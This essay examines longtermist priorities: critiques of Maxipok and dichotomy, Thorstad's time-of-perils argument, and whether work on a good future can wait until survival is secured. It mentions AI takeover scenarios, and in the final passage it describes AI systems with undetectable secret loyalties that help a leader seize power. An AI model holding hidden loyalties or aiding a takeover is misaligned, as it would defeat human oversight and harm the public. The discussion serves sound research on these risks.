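They would look different if dichotomy were true. MacAskill and Assadi define dichotomy as the claim that likely futures form two tight clusters, one near zero and the other at some high value, and that nothing we do can move the future outside them. Suppose every surviving future is worth between 99 and 100, and S is 50%. A perfect project on flourishing could add at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Raising S by about half a percentage point would do as much good.

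Dichotomy alone doesn't show that reducing existential risk should come first. If nobody could change S by more than a thousandth of a point, the small differences between surviving futures could still decide which project is best. So MacAskill and Assadi add the assumptions that people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. They accept both assumptions but dispute dichotomy.

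They point out that a permanent dictator could devote the future to what is good, to what is bad, or to something in between. Anyone defending dichotomy has to explain why the intermediate futures are unlikely.

### Whether good societies converge on the best one

Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best course would provide such an explanation. MacAskill and Assadi compare it to gravity, where a planet captures any object that comes close enough and the rest escape. Similarly, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

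One reason future people might spend most of their wealth on doing good is that they may run out of selfish uses for it. Suppose someone gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on herself and 0.001 × y from spending y on doing good. She spends her first 1,000 units of wealth on herself, because up to that point each unit brings her more satisfaction that way, and spends the rest on doing good. With a million units she would give away 99.9% of her wealth, even though her concern for others is weak. If future people are immensely rich, almost all of them might behave like this.

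MacAskill and Assadi answer that people can also have selfish desires that have no limit, such as living as long as possible or collecting star systems. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. Even those who want to do good may be wrong about what is good, and might fill space with temples to their god. A dictator could learn the moral truth and not care, or avoid moral arguments because he doesn't want to change his mind.

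MacAskill and Assadi also posted a summary, *Against Maxipok* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter gave a further reason to expect convergence. People who want to do what is actually right should pool their evidence about morality, and their views should grow more alike. The commenter accepted that this fails for people with fixed aims. If one person wants to help chickens and another cows, more information won't settle their dispute. Even where the argument works, people might all agree on a mistaken view, and surviving futures would then be similar but not close to the best.

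### Whether value has an upper limit

Most surviving futures could also be nearly as good as the best one if that level of value isn't very hard to reach. On one such theory, the value of the world is V = f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but never passes some limit. MacAskill and Assadi give the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as an example of f. Its limit is 1, and it reaches 0.76 at 1 unit of total wellbeing and 0.995 at 3 units, so a civilisation with 3 units is almost as good as one with 3 million.

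Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that a limit on the value of the whole universe would change little, because humanity's share is so small. MacAskill and Assadi add that any limit has to fall within a narrow range to support Maxipok. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't already close to it, or a long future would add little. If the limit applies to the whole universe, what we should do today could also depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have lived.

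Bad futures cause a larger problem. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which people have used all the resources of the solar system to create beings who live long lives of excruciating pain. They find it plausible that ten times as many such beings would be about ten times as bad. If so, a gamble between that larger hell and a painless end to civilisation would be better than the original hell only if the painless end had more than a 90% chance. (The paper gives the condition as a probability below 0.1, which is correct for the chance of the larger hell.)

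Suppose, then, that goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, and that a happy civilisation in one solar system is already close to the limit. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so a future in which they were all used to cause suffering would be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of such a future were more than 1 in 10²², survival would be worse than extinction on average. Someone with this view might conclude that hastening extinction is one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of Maxipok.

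A commenter on the Forum doubted that the future will contain many lives of suffering, because people whose lives are worse than death could choose to end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering created to carry out a threat. But digital minds might be unable to end their lives if someone else controls their computers. The commenter's argument also works only if the probability of the worst futures is below 1 in 10²², and nobody can justify that much confidence. An upper limit on value supports dichotomy only if there is a similar limit on badness, which MacAskill and Assadi find very implausible.

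### Whether the best use of resources is far better than the rest

Perhaps one use of resources is so much better than all the others that only futures devoted to it are worth much. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. On this view, a civilisation that made anything else would achieve almost no value compared with one that made valorium.

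MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a claim about averages. They consider the ways future civilisations are likely to use resources, excluding harmful uses and those close to the best. They claim that the remaining uses have, on average, less than a thousandth of the value per unit of resources of the very best. The restriction to likely uses matters because civilisations may aim for valuable ones. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but almost every possible arrangement of metal also fails to be a car, and General Motors still makes cars because it is trying to.

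The evidence comes mainly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. Both patterns could hold at once. For example, a parent may find holding newborn twins less than twice as good as holding one baby, but vastly better than eating ice cream.

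People can test their intuitions by choosing between ten years that are constantly as good as the best moments of their lives, and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by almost ten years that are no better than being unconscious. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. If someone prefers the first option and counts each day equally, her choice implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best moments she has known.

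MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are better or that the answer is unclear, but they don't put much weight on this. People didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible. An animal can lose all its chances of having descendants within minutes but can't gain nearly as much that quickly, which may explain why intense pain is easier to produce than intense joy. Other beings might be capable of much greater happiness. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest, but argue that even such a large difference wouldn't establish dichotomy.

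### Divided resources

Different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose the people who want to make valorium control 30% of all resources, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 30% as much as the best possible future. If a fairer division gave the first group 31%, that figure would rise by about one percentage point without anyone preventing an existential catastrophe. The same applies to individuals, who might spend part of their wealth on valorium and the rest on themselves.

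This also weakens the argument from convergence. Even if most societies approach the best course, some might not, and the value of the future would depend on how much the exceptions controlled. If value has an upper limit but badness doesn't, the suffering caused by one group could outweigh the good produced by everyone else.

A commenter on the Forum objected that a division among very many groups would support dichotomy. If 10,000 equally powerful groups each have an independent 20% chance of making valorium, the share that do will almost always be between 19% and 21%. Surviving futures would then be nearly equal in value, and the only thing left to do would be to ensure humanity survives until the division.

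The arithmetic is right, but each group's 20% chance may depend on what people do beforehand. If better education or more open debate raised it to 25%, the whole cluster of outcomes would move from about 20% of the best future's value to about 25%. Dichotomy, as MacAskill and Assadi define it, requires that no action can shift the cluster in this way, but a narrow range of forecasts shows only that luck will make little difference.

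### Uncertainty about dichotomy

Nobody knows whether any of these defences is correct, so the researcher should spread her credence over several possibilities. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that all surviving futures are worth about 99 out of 100, and a 50% chance that they vary widely with an average of 30. If S is 80%, raising every surviving future to 100 would add 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 70) = 28.4 points. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × (0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 30) = 12.9 points. She therefore has reason to consider work on flourishing even though she gives dichotomy a 50% chance of being true.

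This calculation gives the best future the same value whether or not dichotomy is true. If the stakes were much higher with dichotomy, even a small credence in it could dominate her decision. MacAskill and Assadi find no reason to think the stakes are much higher if dichotomy depends on an upper limit to value, because the limit makes the best futures no better, and sometimes worse, on all the standard methods of comparing moral theories. But on some of these methods, the best futures are worth more if valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary goods.

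They object that the same reasoning also applies to multiples far above a thousand. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that valorium is 1,000 times better, a 1% chance that it is 100,000 times better and a 0.01% chance that it is 10 billion times better. These possibilities add 100, 1,000 and a million to the average, so the least likely one contributes the most. An even more extreme theory would contribute more still, and the average might have no finite value. This is an instance of the general problem of tiny chances of vast value, and it makes these methods a weak basis for defending dichotomy.

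### Maxipok as a strict rule and as a rule of thumb

The most important reply on the Forum was that nobody can show Maxipok to be false, because it is a heuristic. A heuristic only has to give good answers more often than other rules the same people could have used. The commenter distinguished the heuristic from "strong Maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should make Maxipok their guiding principle. On this reading, MacAskill and Assadi refuted the strong claim but didn't show that people would do better without the heuristic.

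Bostrom meant Maxipok in this weaker sense too. In his reply to Beckstead, he warned that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be true, until it amounts only to telling people to do what is best. He also granted that global values and coordination might affect the future by degrees. So the world-government case isn't a strong objection to what he recommended, although it does refute the view that the rule should be applied without exception.

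As an alternative, MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include deciding what rights digital minds should have, who may claim resources in space, and how to keep power over advanced AI from ending up with one country or company. They also suggest delaying some permanent decisions, for instance by requiring governments to renew major treaties. These proposals assume that early choices will have lasting effects, which some critics doubt. The 0.1% threshold helps people identify important problems, but not decide which to work on first.

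Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. As another commenter noted, the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but agreeing on which values or institutions to make permanent would be much harder. A group that tried to improve the future against their wishes might have to take drastic action on its own. This is a good practical reason to prefer Maxipok in negotiations between rivals, but it matters less to a researcher choosing a career.

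A weaker form of dichotomy might justify the heuristic. The commenter who defended it suggested that most lock-ins that make the future worse leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so people who follow Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. This disagreement is partly about words. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people use the term in different ways. Because MacAskill's estimate of F is low, counting every future below 10% as a catastrophe would reclassify much of his work on flourishing as work on survival. The world government's 5% loss would still fall outside the definition.

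A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the newsletter version of the summary, objected instead that people don't know how to reduce existential risk, since they can't agree on whether to stop AI development or to press on and try to solve alignment first. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who follows Maxipok, but it isn't a reason to prefer work on flourishing, because predicting how today's institutions will affect the distant future is at least as hard.

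Some people expect near-best futures to follow once alignment is solved. One of them argued in a LessWrong discussion that people would soon want AI to go beyond their immediate instructions and act on what they would choose if they knew more and had thought longer. On this view, AI systems that already followed human intentions could help make this possible. If so, solving alignment would raise both S and F, and separate work on flourishing would add little.

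This is the argument from convergence again, with AI advisers speeding up the convergence. It works only if the people in charge want such advice and follow it, and if their considered wishes turn out to be good. A dictator with a perfectly aligned AI could ask it to keep him in power and never question his values. Another participant in the discussion worried that people might simulate the whole of evolution for fun, with all the suffering that involves.

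The distinction between a strict rule and a heuristic is the most successful of these replies. Under it, Maxipok is a sensible default when preventing catastrophe does much more good than any available alternative. How often that happens depends partly on how likely survival is.

### The world-government case when the risk is high

In MacAskill and Assadi's example, humanity is already 99% likely to survive, so the world government makes almost every possible future worse and benefits only one in a hundred. Suppose instead that the government would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40%, again lowering the future's value by 5%. The existential impact is (0.6 − 0.5) × 100 = 10, and the trajectory impact is 0.6 × (95 − 100) = −3. The expected value rises from 50 to 57, so Maxipok now gives the right answer.

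The next table shows the same calculation for other risks. A surviving future is worth 100 without the world government and 95 with it. The last column gives the largest loss of value worth accepting for each cut in risk.

| Risk of catastrophe | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0% | +1 | −5 | −4 | 1% |
| From 20% to 19% | +1 | −4.05 | −3.05 | 1.2% |
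| From 50% to 40% | +10 | −3 | +7 | 16.7% |
| From 90% to 89% | +1 | −0.55 | +0.45 | 9.1% |
| From 99% to 98% | +1 | −0.10 | +0.90 | 50% |

If an action raises the chance of survival from P_b to P_x, the largest acceptable loss in the value of the future is (P_x − P_b) ÷ P_x, the share of the new chance of survival that comes from the action. A one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a 5% loss only if the chance of survival after the cut is below 20%. Someone who thinks p(doom) is 99% should be willing to lose up to half the value of the future to double the chance of survival.

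A high p(doom) makes this difference only if the action increases the total chance of survival by a large proportion. Suppose the chance of surviving AI is 10%, and the world government does nothing about AI but removes a separate 1% risk from bioterrorism. The total chance of survival rises from 9.9% to 10%. The existential impact is 0.1 and the trajectory impact is −0.5, so the government is still a mistake. Both impacts are a tenth of what they were in the original case, so their ratio is still one to five. A pessimist about AI should give up a lot to reduce the risk from AI, but has no more reason than an optimist to give up as much for protection against something else.

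Work on flourishing can also achieve less when risk is high. If the researcher who was undecided about dichotomy puts S at 10% instead of 80%, perfecting every surviving future would add only 3.6 points, while removing all the risk would add 58. Maxipok should therefore be a better guide for her than for an optimist, unless she could improve the futures in which catastrophe happens, a possibility that MacAskill and Assadi's formula leaves out.

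Even so, she would have been wrong to follow Maxipok in her original choice of career, because alignment research had an existential impact of 0.5 and work on sharing power had a trajectory impact of 1. Maxipok would have led her to the better career only if alignment research could have raised S by more than two percentage points.

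## How risk in later centuries changes the value of reducing it now

A civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced AI in 2060 could still destroy itself in 2160, so preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't guarantee a long future. MacAskill and Trammell left this later risk out of their model because they assumed that it lowers the score of every option equally. But later risk also makes survival less valuable compared with helping people who are poor or ill today. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, under many assumptions, higher estimates of existential risk make reducing that risk less valuable.

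### The constant-risk model

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. A catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on, which gives the future an expected value of

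v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. These add up to v ÷ r, so

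gain = f × r × (v ÷ r) = fv

If every century carries the same risk r, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains the same amount whether r is high or low. When r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls to 18%, and the two extra percentage points of survival are worth 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. When r is 2%, the same 10% cut adds only 0.2 points, but the future it protects is expected to last ten times as long, so the gain is again 0.002 × 50v = 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than v. A reduction of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher, at 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%.

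A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal, but few projects could cut the risk by 10%. Thorstad considers an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth. On this model, that action is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Future centuries could be worth more than this one, but Thorstad finds that such growth raises the value of reducing risk most for optimists. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 4.5v when r is 20% and 49,950v when r is 0.2%. Cutting risk by 10% in every future century gains the pessimist little, about 0.56v with constant value and r at 20%.

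One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the 2022 forum post in which Thorstad presented the argument, thought even this growth was too slow, because a civilisation that used much more of the sun's energy might soon produce a billion times as much value per century as ours. If every century after this one were worth a billion v, a 10% cut would gain about 80 million v with r at 20%, and about 98 million v with r at 2%. So reducing risk could be enormously valuable even if humanity never became safe, but a higher estimate of the risk would still not strengthen the case for reducing it.

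### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks a pessimist's best escape is the "time of perils", an idea he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to a low level for good if humanity gets through. Let N be the number of perilous centuries, r the risk in each of them, and q the risk in every century afterwards. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then

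gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q) ÷ q

The first term is the extra value during the perilous period, which is at most fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future.

Suppose the risk is 50% this century and 0.1% in each later century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it to 45%, so the chance of survival rises by five percentage points. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, v, plus a future worth 999v. The gain is therefore 0.05 × 1,000v = 50v, which is 500 times as much as in the constant-risk model.

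If there are ten perilous centuries, humanity has to survive nine more after this one. At 50% each, its chance of doing so is 1 in 512. The second term falls to 0.05 × 999v ÷ 512, or about 0.1v. The first term is also about 0.1v, so the total gain falls from 50v to about 0.2v. The next table repeats the calculation for perilous periods of other lengths, with later risk still at 0.1%.

| Perilous centuries | Chance of reaching safety at 50% risk | Gain from a 10% cut at 50% risk | Gain from a 10% cut at 20% risk |
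|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50v | 20v |
| 2 | 25% | 25v | 16v |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.2v | 8.3v |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2v | 2.8v |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1v | 0.4v |

The pessimist in the third column has more reason to reduce the danger than the optimist in the fourth if it lasts one or two centuries, but less if it lasts five or more. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die, so she does better to enjoy the days she has.

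Later risk also has to be very low. If there is one perilous century with a 50% risk and each later century has a 1% risk, the 10% cut adds 5v instead of 50v.

### Whether later risk would fall without AI

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall that don't involve AI, and finds them all inconclusive. The first is that humanity may become wiser, for instance by uniting and acting for everyone's benefit. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people already, so a united world would have at most 20 times as much at stake as any of them. That increase is much smaller than the fall in risk from 20% to 0.1%, which is a factor of 200.

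Economic growth might help more, because in a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, rich societies spend more on safety as extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could also be used to cause an impact. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that controlled Earth.

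Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that expected risk should fall over time even if nothing improves, because civilisations that last a long time are mostly ones that were never in much danger. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Her estimate for this century is about 10%. If humanity survives for 20 centuries, the probability that the risk is 20% per century falls from 50% to about 1%, and her estimate for the following century falls to 0.3%.

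This makes the future look much longer, but it doesn't make a 10% cut in risk more valuable. The cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival in the dangerous world, where each point is worth little, and 0.01 points in the safe world, where each point is worth a lot, so the gain is 0.1v in both. Multiplying the average cut in risk by the average value of a surviving future would give about 5v, which is 50 times too high. One commenter also warned against taking credit for both the risk reduction of vulnerable worlds and the long futures of safe ones.

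### Other risks and later generations

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that published estimates often leave these effects out. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This is correct if the cut applies to the risk over the whole billion years. But if the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long. People today can influence the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have to rely on later generations to reduce it after that.

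Later generations may not cooperate. If ours runs a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million per generation, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to the target. Each would have to make sacrifices to be cautious, while most of the benefit went to its descendants, and nobody alive now could punish it for being reckless.

Reducing one risk is also worth less when other risks remain. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity, if that spending cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assume that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, saving a year of life costs about 13 cents. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% per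 century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250. The benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

The third mistake is to assume that the future population will be as large as resources allow. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Digital minds could make this projection irrelevant, since their designers could create them in any number. Much of the case for expecting a vast future may therefore depend on AI, and the case for expecting a safe future may depend on it too.

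### Whether an aligned superintelligence would end the danger

*High risk, low reward* leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils, because the answer depends on issues too difficult to settle in one paper. But for people who fear AI, this is the most important version of the time of perils idea. The researcher Carl Shulman, whose reasons for expecting risk to fall appear in EA Forum's *Duration of the time of perils*, thinks aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. He also thinks advanced technology would make policies stable, so that AI police systems could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

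A commenter on Thorstad's post added that AI may be a risk humanity faces only once. If the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe us out, any hostile AI that comes later will face an opponent that is at least as intelligent and had a head start. By contrast, surviving a pandemic or nuclear war does little to prevent the next one.

These arguments assume that the aligned AI has the power to stop others and keeps using it well. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists five things that would have to be true:

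- It is capable enough to deal with all other existential risks, including war between great powers.
- It can stop anyone from releasing a misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, through every later version of itself.
- No terrorist or would-be dictator ever gains control of it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

The third condition is very demanding. If losing alignment meant extinction, a 1% chance per century that AI systems lose it would reduce the value of a safe future from 999v to 99v. Some of the other conditions are partly political. Preventing the release of engineered viruses might require more surveillance than people would accept, and an AI that obeys its owners can't provide security that they refuse.

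Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers the power that superintelligence would provide a greater danger than losing control of it. Superintelligence would also make other dangerous technologies easier to create. On this view, even if alignment were solved, thousands of people could have obedient systems that can each design a weapon. The danger might also develop slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with smaller disruptions that accumulate and gradually weaken political and economic institutions. If the second kind is the main threat, there may be no single moment after which humanity is safe, and N could be much larger than 1.

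The case for expecting lasting safety is fairly strong if one aligned system, or a stable group of them, can prevent everyone else from doing catastrophic harm, but much weaker if many rivals each control an aligned system. Alignment research alone doesn't determine which of these happens.

### How likely the escape has to be

In his analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, Bernard splits the AI version of the time of perils into 18 premises rather than changing any numbers in Thorstad's model. Six premises concern the present risk, and five are the conditions listed above. Another five concern whether the long future would be good, for example whether animals and digital minds would have decent lives. The last two are moral assumptions, such as giving future lives nearly full weight.

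He concludes that it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability. Anyone who put existential risk first on this basis alone would have to base her decisions on a chance of less than 1%. As an illustration, he notes that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the conclusion would have a 0.00038% chance of being true if each premise had a 50% chance, 0.56% if each had 75%, and 15% if each had 90%.

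Bernard warns against taking these numbers literally, because the premises aren't really independent. For example, an AI that can prevent pandemics can probably also stop a rival AI. He also thinks some of the premises may be unnecessary.

His colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán did vary the numbers, in Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* He compared 20 combinations of how risk changes and how value grows, and also varied how long a reduction in risk lasts. The gain was finite in all 20 but vast in only some, and a large gain required a long-lasting reduction. He also suggests that humanity may face several dangerous periods, which he calls great filters, rather than just one. A later filter with a 50% chance of catastrophe halves the expected value of everything after it.

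Even an unlikely escape can matter, though. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that Thorstad's conclusion requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state. Suppose this century's risk is 50%, and if humanity survives, the risk either falls to 0.1% for good or stays at 50% forever. The next table shows the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk.

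| Chance that later risk falls to 0.1% | Gain from a 10% cut now |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50v |
| 50% | 25v |
| 24% | 12v |
| 1% | 0.6v |
| 0% | 0.1v |

If each of Bernard's five conditions has an independent 75% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 24%. Even at 24%, the gain from reducing risk now is about 120 times what it would be with no chance of safety. Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to people who never ask whether risk will fall, but a moderate chance that risk will fall soon is enough to answer it.

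### Why people with a high p(doom) rely on it

Suppose the researcher, who puts S at 10%, expected a 90% risk in every century. The whole future would then be worth only 0.11v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 90% to 81%, would gain 0.1v. If the risk in each later century were instead 0.1%, the same cut would gain 90v. Nearly all the long-term value of her alignment research therefore depends on later centuries being far safer than this one.

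Most people with a high p(doom) expect risk to be lower in later centuries. One reader of Thorstad's forum post pointed out that estimates such as Ord's one in six cover only this century, and that the people who give them probably don't expect a similar risk in every later one. Thorstad replied that his paper can be read as an argument that pessimists should probably believe in a time of perils.

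Whether a pessimist is justified in this belief depends on why she is pessimistic. If she thinks building the first superintelligence is a uniquely hard technical problem, solving it removes the main danger. But if she is pessimistic because companies and governments are reckless with every powerful technology, they will probably be reckless with the next one too, unless AI takes away their control over it.

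Thorstad accepts that some work on survival may be cheap enough to be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. But someone who expects high risk in later centuries can't defend an expensive project by pointing to trillions of future lives.

### Working on lasting security

Risk in later centuries doesn't change which of the researcher's two careers is better unless one of the careers affects that risk. But it gives her a third option, to make those centuries safer.

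If only one century is perilous, the value of the future simplifies to S × v ÷ q. Lowering q therefore multiplies the value of survival, much as raising F does. The next table starts with a later risk of 0.1% per century.

| S | 10% cut in this century's risk | 10% cut in the risk of every later century | 10% cut in next century's risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90v | 11v | 0.01v |
| 50% | 50v | 56v | 0.05v |
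| 90% | 10v | 100v | 0.09v |

Work on later security, like other work that matters only if humanity survives, is worth more when S is higher. For the researcher, a 10% cut in the present risk is worth about eight times as much as a permanent 10% cut in later risk. For someone who puts S at 90%, the permanent cut in later risk is worth ten times as much as the cut in present risk.

The last column shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on whether the reduction is permanent. A treaty that expires after the next century achieves about a thousandth of what a permanent one would. Useful projects might include finding ways for AI systems to keep their successors aligned, or designing inspections that rival governments would want to continue. Her work on sharing power could also be useful if a fair settlement made later wars less likely.

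As in the world-government case, security can conflict with flourishing. If a permanent system of surveillance lowered later risk from 1% to 0.1% per century but made every later century 20% less valuable, the value of a surviving future would rise from 100v to 800v. But a system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also keep a bad government in power, and the loss could then be 99% instead of 20%. In that case, a surviving future would be worth 10v, a tenth of its value without the system.

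## Whether work on a good future can wait until after survival

If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, people could write a fair constitution afterwards, with more time and better tools, but extinction would make that impossible. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development, argued for putting survival first in the 2025 symposium in which MacAskill and Mogensen took part. He thinks extinction is both likely and near, so people should do all they can to prevent it by pushing for a global moratorium on superintelligence, and work out the other issues once they have more time. He was unhappy with betting on the unlikely futures in which humanity survives anyway, because he wants to live and wants his friends and family to live.

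MacAskill replied that waiting often works, but not always, because a human takeover becomes possible at an earlier stage of AI progress than an AI takeover. A president or a general already has a great deal of power, so seizing the rest would require less capable AI than an AI takeover from nothing would. Colbourn answered that a human takeover might come only a few months earlier, because an AI that can do the work of a military superpower can also do most AI research and soon build something far more capable. The new rulers would then lose power to AI themselves unless they stopped all further development, which he expected them to be too complacent to do.

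The two men disagree here mainly about the order of events. If Colbourn is right, preventing a coup adds little to preventing an AI takeover. If several years separate the two dangers, or if the new rulers halt AI research to protect themselves, a coup could determine the future before anyone solves alignment. An early moratorium would remove much of this danger by stopping anyone from building the AI needed for a coup. But if the moratorium never comes, people who waited for it will not have prepared for anything else.

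### When later is too late

Another argument for waiting does not depend on a halt. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and no other problem will matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the other problems better than we can. Either way, only alignment needs work now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research, greatly speeding up AI progress. They accept that many problems can wait. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs manually today helps only until that AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later, though they want a few people to become experts in it.

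Waiting for AI to help with a problem fails if the problem arrives first. After a coup, if the plotters controlled superintelligence, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI might also damage public debate before anyone has AI that can repair it.

The chance to influence a problem can pass before the problem arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Some work is also slow no matter what tools people have. Negotiating a treaty can take years. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so today's appointments may determine who controls superintelligence.

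Some agreements to share resources are possible only before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning and its rival has an 80% chance. Each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so extra resources matter less to a country that already has many. For the weaker country, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.20. For the stronger one, a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80. Both therefore gain by agreeing beforehand to split the resources 20/80. After the race, the winner would do better by keeping everything, which is worth 1, so the agreement must be binding. If the countries valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, neither would gain from the agreement.

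Early work can also change how soon AI helps, who receives the help and what kind of advice it gives. Better data might make a useful AI adviser available a few months sooner, which could matter a lot during a period of rapid change. Governments could revise their purchasing rules now so that officials can use such advisers in an emergency.

These cases show that a researcher can estimate the trajectory impact of early work by comparing a future in which she does it now with one in which survivors do their best later. If the survivors would do it equally well, her early start gains nothing.

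### Decisions that could become permanent

MacAskill lists possible projects in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful. The table shows the decision behind each of the main projects.

| Work | What could become permanent | Who would decide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI-enabled seizures of power | Control of a country, or the world, by a small group | Political leaders, military commanders and heads of AI companies | Once AI can replace soldiers and officials, possibly before superintelligence |
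| Choosing the values of AI systems | What AI does when orders, laws and moral principles conflict | AI companies, and later whoever governs a superintelligence project | From today's models until people hand major decisions to AI |
| Legal standing for AI systems | Whether digital minds can own themselves, earn money or vote | Legislatures, courts and the companies that own the systems | Over the coming decades, with some decisions probably soon |
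| Space governance | Ownership of nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use | Spacefaring countries and companies | Precedents within a few years, settlement late in the intelligence explosion |
| Collective decision-making | How institutions turn many people's views into one decision | The founders of new national and global institutions | When they set up those institutions |

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. AI could remove this limit on their power. MacAskill draws on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with undetectable secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to AI that excels at strategy or cyberwarfare. Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could restrict even senior executives' access to it. Governments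 could buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single company could subvert the whole army.

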